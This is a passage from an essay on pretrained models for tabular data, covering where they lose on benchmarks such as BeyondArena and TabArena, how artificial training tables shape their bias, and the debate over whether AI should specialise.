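The benchmarks are selective. *TabPFN-3* (2026) notes that TabArena's datasets come from a pool of 1,053. Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues chose BeyondArena's 142 datasets from 1,128 (*Beyond IID*, 2026). They kept only datasets published for a prediction task and excluded those generated by a deterministic function, so a table of parities couldn't qualify. These rules are sensible for a practical benchmark, but they remove some of the datasets on which a shared bias would fail. The case for such a bias would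 be much weaker if, on most problems in a less selective set, the pretrained models lost to methods fitted to each table.

### Tables on which the leading models lose

BeyondArena is harder partly because its test rows can differ systematically from the training rows. In a temporal split, the test rows come later than the training rows. In a grouped split, they come from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital or country. The right split depends on the purpose, even for the same table. An investigator looking for fraud among past transactions can use a random split, but someone who wants to prevent future fraud needs a temporal one.

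In June 2026, Purucker and colleagues compared three pretrained models with eight conventional methods. On half the datasets, at least one pretrained model clearly beat all the conventional methods, and on another 20%, at least one matched the best of them. The pretrained models clearly lost on the remaining 42 datasets, which were large, had many columns, used temporal or grouped splits, or contained columns with many categories.

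Several of these features tend to occur together. Of the datasets with temporal splits, 57% had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the rest. In an analysis of all the features at once, only grouped splits and sizes above 100,000 rows significantly predicted a poor rank for the best pretrained model.

Newer models have reduced these losses. TabPFN-3.5 appeared in September, and its developers had changed the artificial training tables to include more grouped data, more columns and more categories. *TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, 2026) reports that the model matched the best conventional methods on grouped and temporal datasets of up to 100,000 rows, though it handled the group column slightly differently from the official benchmark. Tuned neural networks still led on grouped and temporal data when larger datasets were included.

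Kumo now leads BeyondArena overall, but Qu and colleagues report that its worst ranks are again on grouped splits and on tables with more than 100,000 rows. Its average rank is 7.8 out of 41, so it is often not the best choice for a particular table. The Elo ratings imply that it loses to a tuned RealMLP about one time in four. On TabArena, it wins only 49% of its comparisons with LimiX-2, another pretrained model. On TALENT's 261 datasets, it did better than LimiX-2 on 132 and worse on 95.

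We would expect these losses if a learner needs a suitable bias, since no training table had more than 60,000 rows. But the losses are limited, and broader training data has reduced them. If they persisted on grouped data however much the designers varied the artificial tables, that would support using separate learners for separate kinds of problem.

### How pretraining changes the bias

A pretrained learner still needs a bias, and it gets one from earlier data. A model trained on many tables from a generator learns to approximate Bayesian predictions with that generator as the prior. The no-free-lunch theorems apply to the pretrained model as they do to any other learner.

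To separate the effect of the training tables from that of the architecture, Cheng and colleagues trained an existing model, TabICLv2, on improved artificial tables without changing its architecture. The new tables had more varied functions and more realistic class frequencies, and the generator no longer distorted numerical targets after producing them. They raised the model's TabArena rating by 228 points for predicting numbers but only 12 for predicting classes. Changing the architecture as well added a further 108 points for numbers and 64 for classes. So most of the improvement on numerical targets came from a better match between the artificial tables and real ones.

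Training on longer tables likewise helped mainly on longer datasets. Qu and colleagues trained Kumo in three stages, first with 1,024 rows per table, then with up to 10,240 and finally with up to 60,000. On BeyondArena, the first-stage model did about as well as the finished one on datasets of up to about 1,000 rows, and the second-stage model did so on datasets of up to about 10,000. Yet Kumo does well with thousands of columns, far more than it saw in training. A new task can therefore differ from the training tasks in some ways without hurting performance, and we can't tell which differences matter just by comparing sizes.

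TimesFM shows that a learned bias can help on one continuation and hurt on another. When Aguilar and colleagues gave it data from the sine, its forecast was within 8.9% of the continued wave, far closer than the forecast of the network trained only on those data. When they gave it data from the polynomial, it again forecast a wave, and its error against the polynomial's true continuation was 99.8%.

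The same reasoning applies to general-purpose models trained on text, code and images. Their training data make some new tasks easy and may mislead them on others. This is harder to test because nobody can specify the distribution of those data as precisely as a program specifies the distribution of Kumo's tables. To explain a model's success by a task's resemblance to its training data, researchers would first have to measure that resemblance and use it to predict which new tasks the model will do well on.

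### The dispute over specialisation

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv (2026) use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that AI research should give up generality as its goal. They say that humans aren't general either, but are good at the tasks that mattered for their survival and bad at judging what they can't do. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant only compared with other people, since ordinary computers play much better.

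They also argue that a system with finite energy has almost none for each task if it spreads that energy over infinitely many, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should do better on those. Training a network on several tasks at once can make it worse at each if the tasks compete for its capacity. Their main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and they doubt that a system that also folds laundry could match it.

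They propose aiming for a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure progress by how quickly it acquires new skills. This goal is still very broad, so the disagreement is more about whether one system should do everything than about how much AI should eventually do.

Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, objected that an earlier version of the argument confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean acting well in every computable environment. They consider the human brain general in the weaker sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

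That answer is correct about all possible problems, but it establishes little about the problems people actually have. A theorem about the average over all targets doesn't imply that a specialist in proteins must beat a general system at proteins. The argument about energy also assumes that effort spent on one task is wasted on the others. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, so the question is how much structure useful tasks share.

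The benchmarks for tables include two direct comparisons between a specialised model and a more general one, and the more general model won both. RamanPFN was built for Raman spectra, which record how a material scatters light. Its developers worked with an earlier version of the RamanBench benchmark that contained 52 of its current 61 datasets, but Qu and colleagues report that all three sizes of Kumo rank above RamanPFN. In the other comparison, the general version of *TabPFN-3.5*, with no extra training on time series, beat TabPFN-TS-3, an earlier model designed for them.

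These comparisons favour general models on tables and time series, but the models differed in age, size and training as well as in specialisation. They also don't show that one model could both predict protein structures and fold laundry. A fairer test would give a general system and a specialist the same computing power and the same data for the specialist's task, and let the general system use part of that computing power on unrelated tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues predict that the specialist would win.

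They make an exception for a general system that develops specialised parts, for example by sending different inputs to different groups of weights. This makes the prediction harder to refute, since almost any successful general system could turn out to contain such parts. It also narrows the disagreement, because Hassabis and Musk's claim is about what a system can learn, not how it is organised inside.
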